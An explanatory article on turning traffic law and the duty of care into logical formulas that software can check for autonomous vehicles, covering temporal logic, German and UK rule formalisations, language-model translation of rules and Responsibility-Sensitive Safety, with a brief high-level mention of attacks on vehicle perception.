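# Formal obligations for autonomous vehicles and the protection of their perception systems

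## How a driving duty becomes a rule that software can check

A formal obligation states what an autonomous vehicle ought to do, in language exact enough for software to check whether the vehicle did it. Software cannot check the duty "keep a safe distance" as it stands, because the duty does not specify how many metres count as safe, or whether a driver is at fault when another car has just cut in. Researchers in computer science, control engineering and law therefore rewrite such duties as logical formulas. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that autonomous vehicles have repeatedly broken traffic law on public roads, and that the usual remedy is to translate legal provisions into requirements that specify when a rule applies and what conditions the vehicle must then meet.

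Every check of this kind needs a description of the road, which the vehicle produces from its cameras, radar and laser scanners. If that description is wrong, a correct rule can give a wrong answer. Formal driving rules therefore depend on work in a second field, which protects the vehicle's perception from accidental errors and deliberate attacks.

### One car behind another

A car might be travelling on a highway at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), about 50 metres behind a slower car in the same lane. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design, in which a chain of software modules handles this situation, each using the output of the one before it.

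Cameras, radar and LiDAR (a laser scanner that measures distances) first deliver raw images and point clouds, while a localisation layer works out where the vehicle is on the map. The perception module turns this data into a list of objects. *MoDitector* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a method for testing driving software module by module, represents the list as a set of bounding boxes, one for each detected object. In this example, the list holds a single box for a car 50 metres ahead, moving at 27 metres per second. Prediction adds a trajectory, a series of positions that the other car will probably occupy over the next few seconds. Planning then produces a path for the vehicle itself, a series of waypoints that keep it in its lane and slow it to 27 metres per second. Control converts the waypoints into steering, throttle and brake commands.

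The planner cannot observe another car directly and receives only the box that represents it. The perceived state is the description of the surroundings that perception passes on, and it may differ from the true state, which is the actual situation on the road. A tester can compare the two in a simulator. Wang and colleagues do this by recording the outputs of the vehicle's modules alongside the simulator's record of where every object is. A car on a public road has no separate record of the true state to compare with its perceived state.

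Some vehicles do not contain this chain. They use an end-to-end system, a single neural network that maps sensor data directly to driving commands. Nebot and Berrio Perez date Tesla's move to such a network to version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, in 2024, and regard the approach as an increasingly dominant commercial strategy. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) still describes the state of the art as predominantly modular. The disagreement matters because checking a rule about the gap requires a number for the gap. A modular system produces that number at the output of perception, but an end-to-end network need not produce it at all, so whoever wants to check such a car against the rule may have to add a separate perception module.

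### Mission and obligation

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, distinguish a car's mission, which is to get from A to B, from its obligations, which constrain how it gets there. A car that tailgates all the way to B accomplishes its mission but violates an obligation.

A permission is something the vehicle may do without violating any obligation, and a prohibition is an obligation to refrain. In one paper's driving examples (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020), *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*), the vehicle has an obligation not to rear-end another car, and it may have permission to drive on the shoulder if the car ahead brakes suddenly. A car that never uses the shoulder does nothing wrong, so software that looks for violations will never report a "violated permission". Permissions enter a rule set as exceptions to what it otherwise forbids.

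Obligations also differ from facts in that they remain true when they are violated. If the gap shrinks to 30 metres, "the gap is 50 metres" becomes false, but "the car ought to keep 40 metres" is still true, and this is when it matters. Strictly, obligations therefore need their own logic. Much of the work on driving rules instead writes down only the content of the duty, "the gap is always at least 40 metres", and counts every failure of that sentence as a violation. This shortcut works well enough for detecting violations.

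### What a check can establish

A formal specification is a requirement written in a language with exact mathematical meaning. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, a workshop report by Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), describes a pattern that many specifications follow, in which the system assumes that some properties hold and guarantees others. For the two cars, an engineer might assume that the car ahead never brakes harder than 8 metres per second squared and that the reported gap is correct to within a metre. The specification would then guarantee that the cars never touch, but only if both assumptions hold.

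To check a guarantee before the car drives, engineers need a system model, a mathematical description of how the car and traffic can behave. A real car has infinitely many possible positions and speeds. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) explains that a common solution is to represent the physical system with a model that has finitely many states. For example, one could sort the gap into three bands (under 40 metres, 40 to 60, over 60) and the relative motion into three more (closing, steady, opening), which makes nine states, and then record which states can follow each one.

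Model checking is an automatic search that decides whether every behaviour of such a model satisfies a formula. If a behaviour violates the formula, the search can usually return it as a counterexample that engineers can study step by step. The drawback is that the number of states multiplies with each added car, so nine states for one neighbouring car become 81 for two and 729 for three.

Theorem proving establishes a property by deduction and can handle continuous quantities directly. Robohub's *Perfecting self-driving cars* compares it to proving that x + y equals y + x without trying every pair of numbers. It takes more human effort than model checking, since an expert often has to guide the proof, which may partly explain why it is rarer. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, a 2018 survey by Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, counted 32 uses of model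 checkers and 3 of theorem provers.

Both methods examine a model, whereas a runtime monitor is software that checks a rule against data from a running vehicle and reports violations. It checks the real program, but only on the runs that take place, so a record without violations does not prove that the vehicle will obey the rule in later runs.

Ishii (2026), in *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, used a proof and a monitor together on the control stage of Autoware, an open-source driving platform. A detailed model of the controller contained trigonometric functions that made proof difficult, so Ishii replaced it with a looser model in which the controller may pick any curvature and acceleration within stated limits. Ishii then used the proof assistant KeYmaera X to prove that this model keeps the vehicle close to its planned path and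 speed and can bring it to its target. To check whether the actual software behaves like the model, Ishii recorded the controller's signals in two simulators and compared them with the model's assumptions. The software reached its targets to within roughly 0.2 to 0.4 metres in position and 0.8 metres per second in speed.

The proof covers every behaviour of the model and the recordings cover the simulated runs, but neither covers perception, because the controller takes the planned path as given. The theorem would still hold if perception missed a vehicle and the car followed its planned path into it.

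### Always, eventually, next, until

Driving duties are mostly about time, so they are usually written in temporal logic, which describes how events unfold. The resulting rules mainly use four of its operators.

- Always: the car always keeps at least 40 metres behind the car ahead.
- Eventually: after overtaking, the car eventually returns to its original lane.
- Next: if the car ahead is braking now, this car is braking at the next time step.
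- Until: the car stays in its lane until the neighbouring lane is clear.

Read as standard logic, the last sentence requires the neighbouring lane to become clear eventually, although in everyday English it doesn't. A car that waits beside an endless column of trucks would then violate the formula even though it has done nothing wrong. Whoever writes the rule therefore has to choose a weaker operator.

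"Always" rules typically express safety, which Farrell and colleagues describe as something bad never happening. "Eventually" rules express liveness, meaning that something good will happen. A monitor can detect a breach of the distance rule when it occurs, but it can't detect a breach of an "eventually" rule that has no deadline, because the car might still return to its lane later. Practical rules therefore set deadlines.

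Signal temporal logic (STL) can express deadlines and measured quantities. Its basic statements compare a signal with a number, such as d ≥ 40 for a gap of d metres, and its temporal operators carry time intervals. "For the next two seconds the gap is always at least 40 metres" becomes G[0,2] (d ≥ 40), where G ("globally") means always. The operator F ("finally") means eventually. Researchers now use STL for testing, as in the driving benchmark *ScenicRules* (2026). *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) uses it to estimate how often a simulated car will break a rule.

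STL also yields a number, the satisfaction margin, that measures by how much a recorded behaviour meets or breaks a rule. The literature calls it "robustness", a word that means something else for neural networks. *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025), which presents a software library that generates monitors from STL rules, explains how to compute the margin. For a comparison such as d ≥ 40, the margin is d − 40. "Not" reverses the sign, and "or" takes the larger of two margins. "Always" takes the smallest margin in the interval, and "eventually" takes the largest. For "p until q", each instant in the interval gives a value, which is the smaller of q's margin at that instant and p's lowest margin before it, and the overall margin is the largest of these values.

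Suppose the perception module reports the gap once a second.

| Time (s) | Reported gap d (m) | d − 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52 | +12 |
| 1 | 44 | +4 |
| 2 | 47 | +7 |

The margin of G[0,2] (d ≥ 40) is the smallest number in the last column, +4, so the car obeyed the rule with 4 metres to spare. Had the middle reading been 38, the margin would have been −2, and the car would have violated the rule by 2 metres. The rule F[0,2] (d ≥ 50) requires the gap to reach 50 metres at some point. The original readings give +2, −6 and −3 for this rule, and its margin is the largest of these, +2.

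The number reflects only the worst moment, not how long it lasts, so a car that dips to 38 metres for one reading scores the same −2 as a car that stays at 38 throughout. Scoring a rule that combines distance with speed also means comparing metres with metres per second, which makes sense only after someone has chosen a scale for each.

When software monitors a moving car, it may be too early to tell whether the car has satisfied a rule about the future. *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues, 2015) shows how to evaluate a rule on an incomplete recording. RTAMT can instead rewrite a rule with a deadline as a rule about the past and deliver the verdict when the deadline expires. If the duty is to restore the gap within two seconds, the verdict comes two seconds late, which is fine for an audit but less suitable for an emergency.

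A system can also satisfy a conditional rule only because the condition never occurs. Yamaguchi and colleagues use the example of a system that must grant each request within five time units. If no request ever arrives, the system satisfies the rule, but nobody learns how it handles requests. Similarly, a car satisfies the rule "if the car ahead brakes, slow down within two seconds" on a day when the car ahead never brakes.

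### Whose gap is it?

The readings in the table came from perception. Suppose each was 10 metres too long. The true gaps were then 42, 34 and 37 metres, and the true margin was −6. The monitor reported +4 even though the formula, the arithmetic and the software were all correct. For a rule this simple, if no reading is off by more than e metres, the true margin lies within e metres of the computed one, so a result of +4 is safe against errors of up to 4 metres. If perception misses the car ahead altogether, there is no gap to compute, and a rule that begins "if there is a vehicle ahead" passes because its condition is false, as just described.

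Some perception errors are harmless. Wang and colleagues point out that failing to detect a distant vehicle need not cause a collision if that vehicle has no bearing on the car's path. Rain or glare may cause an error at random, possibly at a moment when it does not matter, but an attacker can choose a moment when it does.

An adversarial input is a change that someone makes to a scene or sensor signal in order to cause a perception error. *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (Curran, Liu and colleagues, 2024) divides such attacks into indirect ones, which alter the surroundings, and direct ones, which feed a false signal into the sensor. Pavement markings that mislead lane detection are an indirect attack, while a laser that makes a LiDAR lose an object or register one that is not there is a direct attack. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception,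 Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) mentions subtle alterations of the input that make a network mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign.

Farrell and colleagues list the correctness of a perception component among the things that existing specification languages do not capture, so "perception is correct" cannot simply be added to the list of assumptions and verified. "The gap is at least 40 metres" is easy to write as a formula, but "this image contains a car" is not, because nobody has a mathematical definition of what a car looks like in an image. The rule check therefore runs on the perceived state, and a passed check shows that this state satisfies the rule, but not necessarily that the actual situation on the road does.

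## Translating traffic law into logical formulas

Section 4(1) of the Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung (StVO), the German road traffic regulations, requires drivers, as a rule, to keep enough distance to stop behind the vehicle ahead even if it brakes suddenly. It also forbids the driver in front to brake hard without a compelling reason. It gives no distance in metres and has no provision for cut-ins. *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, 2020) turns this paragraph and several others into formulas, and its distance rule shows how much a translator has to add to the legal text.

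### One rule, step by step

Maierhofer and colleagues first collect legal material on a subject, including the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic (the treaty behind many national codes), court decisions and advice from lawyers. They then restate each duty in ordinary language so that lawyers can check it before it is written as a logical formula. At this stage, they split Section 4(1) into two rules, one about distance and one about unnecessary braking.

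The formalized distance rule says roughly that the automated vehicle must keep a safe distance from every vehicle ahead of it in its lane. If another vehicle cuts in and makes the gap too short, the automated vehicle must restore the distance within a set time. This one specific exception replaces the statute's "as a rule".

The next step is to define the four predicates needed to express this rule. A predicate is a statement that is true or false of particular vehicles at a particular moment.

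- In front: the other vehicle's rear bumper is further along the road than the automated vehicle's front bumper.
- Same lane: the two vehicles occupy at least one lane in common.
- Cut-in: the other vehicle occupies more than one lane, one of them the automated vehicle's, and is heading towards it.
- Safe distance: the gap is larger than a computed minimum.

A car halfway through a lane change occupies two lanes, so under the second definition it must keep a safe distance from the vehicles ahead in both.

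The fourth predicate contains most of the law. The minimum is the distance the automated vehicle needs to stop, including its reaction time, minus the distance the vehicle ahead needs to stop:

d_safe = v² / 2b + v·t − v_o² / 2b_o

Here v is the automated vehicle's speed, b its maximum deceleration and t its reaction time, while v_o and b_o are the speed and maximum deceleration of the vehicle ahead. Maierhofer and colleagues set b to 10 metres per second squared, b_o to 10.5 and t to 0.3 seconds. For the two cars of the previous section, travelling at 30 and 27 metres per second, this gives 45 + 9 − 34.7, or about 19 metres. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the subject of the next section, uses a similar formula.

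That is a short gap at 108 km/h. With a reaction time of one second, which is closer to what a human driver needs, the same formula gives about 40 metres. German drivers also learn a rule of thumb, cited by Manas and colleagues, that the gap in metres should be half the speedometer reading, which gives 54 metres. All three distances are defensible readings of section 4(1), and the largest is almost three times the smallest. Whoever picks the reaction time therefore decides much of what the rule requires, even though the choice looks like a technical detail.

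The last step joins the predicates in metric temporal logic (MTL). MTL has time intervals like STL, but its basic statements are simply true or false, so it yields no satisfaction margin. With ∧ for "and", ¬ for "not" and ⇒ for "implies", the rule is:

G ( same lane ∧ in front ∧ ¬O[0,3] ( cut-in ∧ P(¬cut-in) ) ⇒ safe distance )

Two of the operators refer to the past. O ("once") means that something held at some point in the stated past interval, and P ("previously") means that it held at the previous time step. A cut-in has just begun if it is happening now but was not happening one step ago. The formula therefore requires a safe distance at all times from any vehicle ahead in the same lane, unless that vehicle began to cut in within the last three seconds.

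Suppose an automated vehicle is travelling at 30 metres per second and needs a gap of 19 metres, and a car doing 27 metres per second cuts in 15 metres ahead. If the automated vehicle brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, it satisfies the safe-distance predicate again after about one second, mainly because a slower car needs less room. If it doesn't brake, the gap shrinks to 6 metres after three seconds, and until then the formula isn't violated. The lawyers' version requires the vehicle to recover the distance, but the formula requires only that the distance be safe again by the end of the three seconds. That period starts when the other car first crosses the lane marking, so if its driver takes four seconds to drift across, the exemption expires before the manoeuvre is finished.

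The formula is still a fair translation. Three seconds is reasonable, and a court would probably also give the driver some time. But neither the three seconds nor the 0.3 appears in the statute, so a vehicle that passes the check has obeyed the statute only as the people who wrote the formula interpret it.

### What researchers have encoded so far

The idea of treating traffic law as engineering requirements came partly from a worry about blame for collisions. In *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles* (2015), Rizaldi and Althoff argued that a vehicle cannot be held responsible for a collision if one can prove that it always obeys the traffic rules. They formalised some highway rules from the Vienna Convention in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that checks every step of a mathematical argument.

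Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017), in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, then moved to national law and to overtaking. They first wrote the German rules with phrases such as "maintaining safe distance" left undefined, then defined each phrase in terms of position, speed and acceleration. Isabelle can also generate program code from such definitions, so the monitor that checks the vehicle comes from the same proof environment as the rules, which removes the risk of a programmer misreading the formula. The work was slow, and *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) counts three overtaking rules in the result. These were written in linear temporal logic (LTL), which has "always" and "until" but no durations, so it cannot directly express a three-second exemption.

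Later rule sets are larger. Maierhofer and colleagues published nine interstate rules in their 2020 paper and put a longer list online. The *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) describe the largest set, from a project in which a car manufacturer, a law firm and the software company BTC Embedded Systems formalised 111 StVO rules relevant to highway driving. They implemented only some of these rules as monitors, which they ran on simulated traffic.

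Maierhofer and colleagues tested their rules on more than 2,500 human-driven vehicles, most of them from highD, a collection of drone recordings of German highways. The recordings last several seconds per vehicle.

| Rule | Vehicles that complied |
|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 62.92% |
| Do not brake without need | 94.93% |
| Keep to the speed limits | 77.92% |
| Do not impede traffic flow | 99.79% |
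| Do not stop on the interstate | 100% |
| Do not drive faster than traffic to the left | 99.17% |
| Do not reverse or turn around | 100% |
| Leave room for an emergency lane | 100% |
| All of the above | 36.56% |

Almost two thirds of the drivers (63%) broke at least one rule. The violation rates for the individual rules add up to about 65%, so hardly any drivers broke more than one. The distance rule was lenient because it assumed that human drivers react in 0.3 seconds. More of them would have broken it if it had used a realistic reaction time.

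The perfect scores mean less than they seem to because the recordings hardly tested three of the eight rules. Maierhofer and colleagues acknowledge that no recorded vehicle stopped, turned around or met the kind of congestion in which drivers must leave an emergency lane. A ninth rule, about vehicles joining from a ramp, was not evaluated because the recordings had no ramps.

Intersections are harder to formalize. In 2022, Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff followed with five intersection rules in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, covering stop signs, traffic lights, right before left, priority signs and left turns. To keep the task manageable, they assumed that the automated vehicle has an unobstructed view, and they left out pedestrians, cyclists, buses and police officers who direct traffic. These are large omissions for a rule set about urban intersections,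 and the paper lists pedestrians and cyclists as future work.

The translators' stop-sign rule requires a vehicle that passes the line to have stood still within one metre of it for three seconds. The German sign orders drivers to stop and give way, so the translators again added the three seconds themselves. On drone recordings of two German intersections, about 90% of vehicles complied, but most of the recorded vehicles never passed the stop sign and so satisfied the rule because its condition was false. Among the drivers who faced the sign, compliance must have been far lower. Many rolled through slowly, and others stopped on the line or just past it. In a separate set of simulated scenarios, about 18% of vehicles violated the traffic-light rule, mostly by stopping slightly too late.

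When recorded human drivers violate a formalized traffic rule, they may have broken the law, or the formula may be stricter than the law. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020), which presents LTL rules for dual carriageways, illustrates the second case. Testing its rules on a public dataset exposed errors in the predicates. Recorded traffic is therefore useful for debugging a translation, but it can't show whether the corrected version is right, since nobody knows how many of the recorded drivers a court would have fined.

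### Vague words

Legislators often choose vague words on purpose. Maierhofer and colleagues suggest that traffic rules are imprecise because courts must be able to decide cases with missing evidence, and that vehicles that record their surroundings have less need for this imprecision. Their argument holds for missing evidence, but vagueness also lets courts consider circumstances that nobody listed in advance, which better recordings don't help with.

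Translators have tried several ways around the problem, one of which is to follow the courts. The right-before-left rule lets a car enter an intersection only if it does not "endanger" a car coming from the right. Maierhofer and colleagues draw on a legal commentary and German court decisions to define the word through the area where the two cars' paths overlap. A car in that area endangers the other if the other will arrive within one second, or if the other is at most 15 metres away and braking at 1 metre per second squared or more. The car must also stay out of the area until half a second after the other has left. The researchers chose these numbers themselves, and their paper lists them as user-defined parameters. One odd side effect is that a driver who slows down for a cat counts as endangered by whoever is in the intersection, because the definition does not include the reason for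 braking.

A second way is to ask what drivers normally do. Manas and colleagues report that Yu and others examined hundreds of recorded lane changes to find the sideways deviation that typically disturbs another driver. This resembles how courts judge reasonableness, but it copies human habits as well as human judgement. If the same method were used to set the safe distance from the highD recordings, drivers who follow too closely would influence the result.

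The 111-rule project has two versions of each rule, one to detect definite compliance and one to detect definite violations. At 108 km/h, for example, a gap above 54 metres might definitely comply with the distance rule and one below 19 metres might definitely violate it. A gap in between would trigger neither version. This seems the most honest of the three methods for an audit because it leaves unclear cases to a lawyer. It is less useful to a planner, which has to pick a gap, but a cautious planner can choose one that definitely complies.

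### Exceptions and excusable violations

The cut-in exception is part of the formula's condition, as exceptions in temporal logic usually are. Such conditions can grow quickly, as in the rule against passing on the right. In Maierhofer and colleagues' version, the vehicle may not drive faster than traffic in the lanes to its left. It may do so if that traffic is queuing, slow or congested and the vehicle is less than 20 km/h faster. It may also do so if a broad line separates the lanes, or if it is on an access ramp while traffic on the main carriageway flows freely. Each exception needs its own predicates and thresholds. For example, "congestion" means at least three vehicles ahead in the lane at no more than 10 km/h. Adding another exception means changing the formula and checking all of it again.

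Defeasible logic avoids this by letting a stronger rule override a weaker one. One rule might say that a driver must not cross a solid line. Another might say that a driver may cross it with care to pass a stalled vehicle, together with a note that the second beats the first. In ordinary logic the two rules would contradict each other as soon as a van broke down. In defeasible logic the weaker rule gives way in that one situation and applies everywhere else, and a new exception is a new rule that leaves the old ones untouched. A compliance checker for the overtaking rules of Queensland, which *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* describes, handles exceptions and conflicts by setting priorities in this way. Somebody still has to decide which rule is stronger, and the statute may not settle it. (Ranking whole sets of duties is a subject for the later section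 on duties that conflict.)

Conflicts between two rules may also go unnoticed until both apply at once on the road. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes to search for such conflicts in advance by modelling each rule as a timed automaton, a state machine with clocks. Running several of these automata in parallel should reveal situations in which no behaviour satisfies all the rules.

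Drivers sometimes have a good reason to break a traffic rule even when no exception applies. A driver who speeds to hospital with a dying passenger has broken the limit, but a court may decline to punish the driver. Henry Prakken's 2017 article *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law* is an early treatment of the wider problem. In *Mind the Gaps*, Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025) built a system that separates detecting a violation from judging it.

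Researchers encoded the UK Highway Code's rules on junctions, numbers 170 to 183, in Logical English, a restricted form of English that software can translate into Prolog, a programming language based on logical rules. They then ran the rules in a small simulated town with three roads and two intersections. Simulated roadside monitors register a potential violation whenever a vehicle enters an intersection on red without stopping. A separate validator then checks whether the rules gave that vehicle permission to enter. If they did, as they do for an ambulance, the violation is "mitigated". Otherwise, as for an ordinary car, it is "punishable" and leads to a penalty.

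The validator treats a vehicle as unpermitted whenever it cannot derive a permission, which is how Prolog normally handles "not". New exceptions are therefore easy to add as further permissions, much as in defeasible logic. However, a missing fact counts against the driver, so the system punishes an ambulance if nobody recorded that it was one.

It is less clear that the system captures excuses. The ambulance had permission, so strictly it violated nothing, and the monitor flagged it as a suspected violator only because the camera records just a plate and a speed. The driver on the way to hospital had no permission, so under the published rules that case would be punishable unless someone first turned the emergency into a permission. Sartor and colleagues discuss medical emergencies but leave most of the reasoning about them to future work. They also assume that the vehicle's sensor readings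 are correct.

### Can a language model do the translation?

Nine rules, or even 111, are a small part of a traffic code, and every country has its own code. Researchers have therefore asked large language models to write the formulas. Manas and Paschke (2025) describe one such system, TR2MTL, in *Knowledge Integration Strategies in Autonomous Vehicle Prediction and Planning*. Introduced in 2024, it prompted a model to reason step by step from a rule in English to a formula in MTL, and it kept a human in the loop. Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) report in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* that TR2MTL achieved strong accuracy on a curated set of rules, and they set out to do the translation without a human.

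The test material is a narrow but difficult set of twenty rules that German courts derived from a single road marking, the solid white line. One rule forbids drivers to use the oncoming lane when overtaking on a road with this marking. Another allows properly stored cargo to protrude over the line if it would otherwise endanger traffic on the right, provided that it does not endanger oncoming traffic.

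The method uses a single prompt to take the model through four stages. The model first identifies who acts, what the rule forbids or allows, and which facts the rule assumes, such as that a solid line separates opposing traffic. It then describes the scene in plain language, maps the description to Prolog predicates, and outputs the finished rule with a short explanation. Zin and colleagues compared this method with two simpler prompts that gave the model 19 worked examples and no stages, one starting from the rule's ordinary wording and the other from a version in near-Logical English.

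The four-stage prompt produced 15 correct translations out of 20, compared with 12 for the ordinary wording and 11 for the near-Logical English. People judged a translation correct if the code ran and was faithful to the original rule, and incorrect if it was only partly right. The paper does not report how often different judges agreed.

Twenty rules are too few to rank the methods. The four-stage prompt succeeded on four rules that the ordinary wording got wrong and failed on one that it got right, a difference that could easily be chance. The experiments also used GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, and newer models may well do better. The list of errors seems more durable. One prompt turned a lane for traffic going straight *or* left into a lane for traffic going straight *and* left. No method captured the rule that a driver must not begin to overtake where the lane is too narrow to do so without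 crossing the line. "Stop until the light turns green" tended to become a permanent prohibition, because plain Prolog has no operators for time. Where a rule was vague, the model wrote a predicate called "safe distance" without defining it in metres, which is the hardest part of the work.

All of these errors can occur in code that runs. A monitor built on a mistranslated rule will still give definite verdicts, but about the wrong duty. With a success rate of 75%, a person has to check every rule to find the quarter that were mistranslated. Manas and colleagues mention a more conservative route in which legal experts write each rule in a restricted English that a program converts to MTL in a fixed way. This makes the conversion predictable, although the experts can still misjudge the law.

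### What the law asks of the vehicle

Everything so far translates rules that legislators wrote for human drivers. Which of them bind a vehicle without one depends on the country.

The UK Highway Code mixes two kinds of rule. Sartor and colleagues explain that the rules with "MUST" or "MUST NOT" restate statutes, such as the Road Traffic Act 1988, and that breaking them is an offence. Most of the others use "should" or "take extra care" and describe how a good driver behaves. A 2022 addition to the Code states that users are not responsible for how a self-driving vehicle behaves while it is driving itself in a valid situation. Sartor and colleagues argue that the burden then falls mostly on manufacturers and programmers, who would be liable if the system performed worse than a human taking due care.

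As enacted, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to draw up safety principles for the vehicles themselves, aimed at a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". It also treats a vehicle as driving legally if the risk that it commits a traffic infraction is acceptably low. The formulas above are stricter because they all begin with "always", so a single violation makes them false. One violation on a monitor's record would not show that a vehicle falls short of the Act. Better evidence would be the rate of violations over many kilometres, compared with the rate for careful and competent drivers, who are presumably not the average drivers in the highD recordings.

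German law is closer to what the logicians describe. The 2021 amendment to the Road Traffic Act requires a vehicle with an autonomous driving function to comply by itself with the traffic rules addressed to drivers. If it could continue its journey only by breaking traffic law, it must enter a minimal-risk state, propose a manoeuvre and let a human supervisor decide whether to approve the manoeuvre. A vehicle stuck behind a broken-down van at a solid line would therefore stop and request approval to pass it. To detect that every way forward breaks a rule, the vehicle needs the rules in a form it can compute with.

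## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety: the duty of care as a formula

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules with formulas, based on the duty of care in tort law rather than the traffic codes discussed in the previous section. This duty requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Mobileye, a company that builds driver-assistance and self-driving systems, introduced RSS in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017).

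Their motive was partly statistical. They estimated that human drivers in the United States have about one fatal accident per million hours of driving, and argued that society would want machines to be a thousand times safer. Showing this would take about 30 billion miles of test driving, which would have to start over after any change to the planning software. A proof would take less work, provided that someone can specify what it should prove.

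Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) can't prove that a car will never be in an accident. A car in the middle lane of a busy highway, surrounded by other vehicles, can't stop one of them from hitting it. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) agrees that no single car can ensure absolute safety by its own behaviour. RSS therefore aims for a car that never *causes* an accident, which requires a definition of causing one.

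### The five rules

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues begin with five rules that they regard as common sense:

1. Don't run into the car ahead.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Treat right of way as something that others give you. A driver with a green light must still brake for a car stuck in the junction if there is room to do so.
4. Be careful where you cannot see well, for example beside a parked bus that may hide a child.
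5. If you can avoid an accident without causing another, do so.

The rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety must also allow normal driving, since a car that waits for a gap large enough to disturb nobody would block traffic. It must be feasible to verify that a car follows the rules, so each one concerns what the car does now, not the distant consequences of its actions.

### How long is a safe gap?

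The first rule leads to the best-known formula, which gives the shortest gap that still lets the rear car stop in the worst case. In this case, the front car suddenly brakes hard. The rear car takes a moment to respond, possibly accelerating during that time, and then brakes only gently until it stops.

It is enough to check the gap at the start and once both cars have stopped. The front car brakes harder, so from the moment the two cars have equal speeds, it is always the slower one, and the gap shrinks until both are stationary. The minimum gap is therefore the rear car's total stopping distance minus the front car's:

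d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / 2b_min − v_f² / 2b_max

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, and a is the highest acceleration during that time. The rear car brakes at a rate of at least b_min, and the front car at a rate of at most b_max. If the front car is so much faster that the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 2 m/s², gentle braking of 4 m/s² and hard braking of 8 m/s².

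| Part of the manoeuvre | Distance (m) |
|---|---|
| Rear car travels at 20 m/s for 0.5 s | 10 |
| Extra distance because it accelerates to 21 m/s | + 0.25 |
| Rear car brakes from 21 m/s at 4 m/s² | + 55.125 |
| Front car brakes from 20 m/s at 8 m/s² | − 25 |
| Minimum gap | 40.375 |

About 30 of these 40 metres come from the difference in braking. Maierhofer and colleagues' formula for German interstates has nearly the same shape, but it leaves out the acceleration and assumes that both cars brake almost equally hard. With their parameters, it requires only 7 metres for the same two cars. The German rule of thumb, half the speedometer reading in metres, gives 36 metres.

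### When a short gap becomes a violation

Under RSS, a gap of less than 40.375 metres is "dangerous", but the rear car violates the rule only if it fails to make the proper response. For the first half second it may do anything except accelerate at more than 2 metres per second squared. After that it must brake at 4 metres per second squared or more until the gap is safe again. A car that has stopped too close to another must not set off.

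A short proof shows that such a car never hits the one ahead. A collision can only follow a dangerous situation, and every dangerous situation begins when the gap is exactly the safe distance. The safe distance is defined so that the proper response from that gap avoids a collision. The response ends with either a safe gap or the rear car stopped, and the same argument applies to the next dangerous situation.

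*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes an RSS rule as a condition paired with a response that avoids collisions whenever it starts with the condition true. An inspector can treat each vehicle as a black box, checking whether the car followed the rule without needing to understand how a neural network chose its path. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, likewise presents RSS more as a way to break safety down into conditions that people can check than as a way to drive.

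RSS has a similar formula for sideways distance. It sets the minimum gap so that if two cars drift towards each other during the response time and then brake sideways, a small space remains between them. A situation is dangerous only if the sideways and lengthwise gaps are both too short, so two cars can drive side by side in neighbouring lanes if the sideways gap is large enough.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety settles the cut-in problem from the previous section by using the gap that became too short last to determine who has to respond. If a car in the next lane is only 15 metres ahead and drifts over, the distance along the road was already too short and the sideways distance becomes too short last, so the driver cutting in must stop moving sideways. Maierhofer and colleagues needed a three-second exemption to protect the car behind, whereas here the protection follows from the order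 of events. If the other driver keeps coming, the fifth rule still requires the car behind to brake or swerve, provided this doesn't cause a second accident.

A car can work out its response to each nearby vehicle separately and then obey the strictest limit. This works because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues never require a driver to speed up for a tailgater. If they did, a car with a tailgater behind it and a braking car ahead would have contradictory duties.

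### What the no-collision claim assumes

The theorem guarantees that a single car following the rule won't hit the car ahead, as long as the car ahead does not reverse or brake harder than b_max. If the front car in the example brakes at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8, it stops after 20 metres instead of 25, and a rear car that does only what the rule requires hits it at about 6 metres per second (23 km/h). A real car would probably brake harder than the minimum and avoid the collision, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

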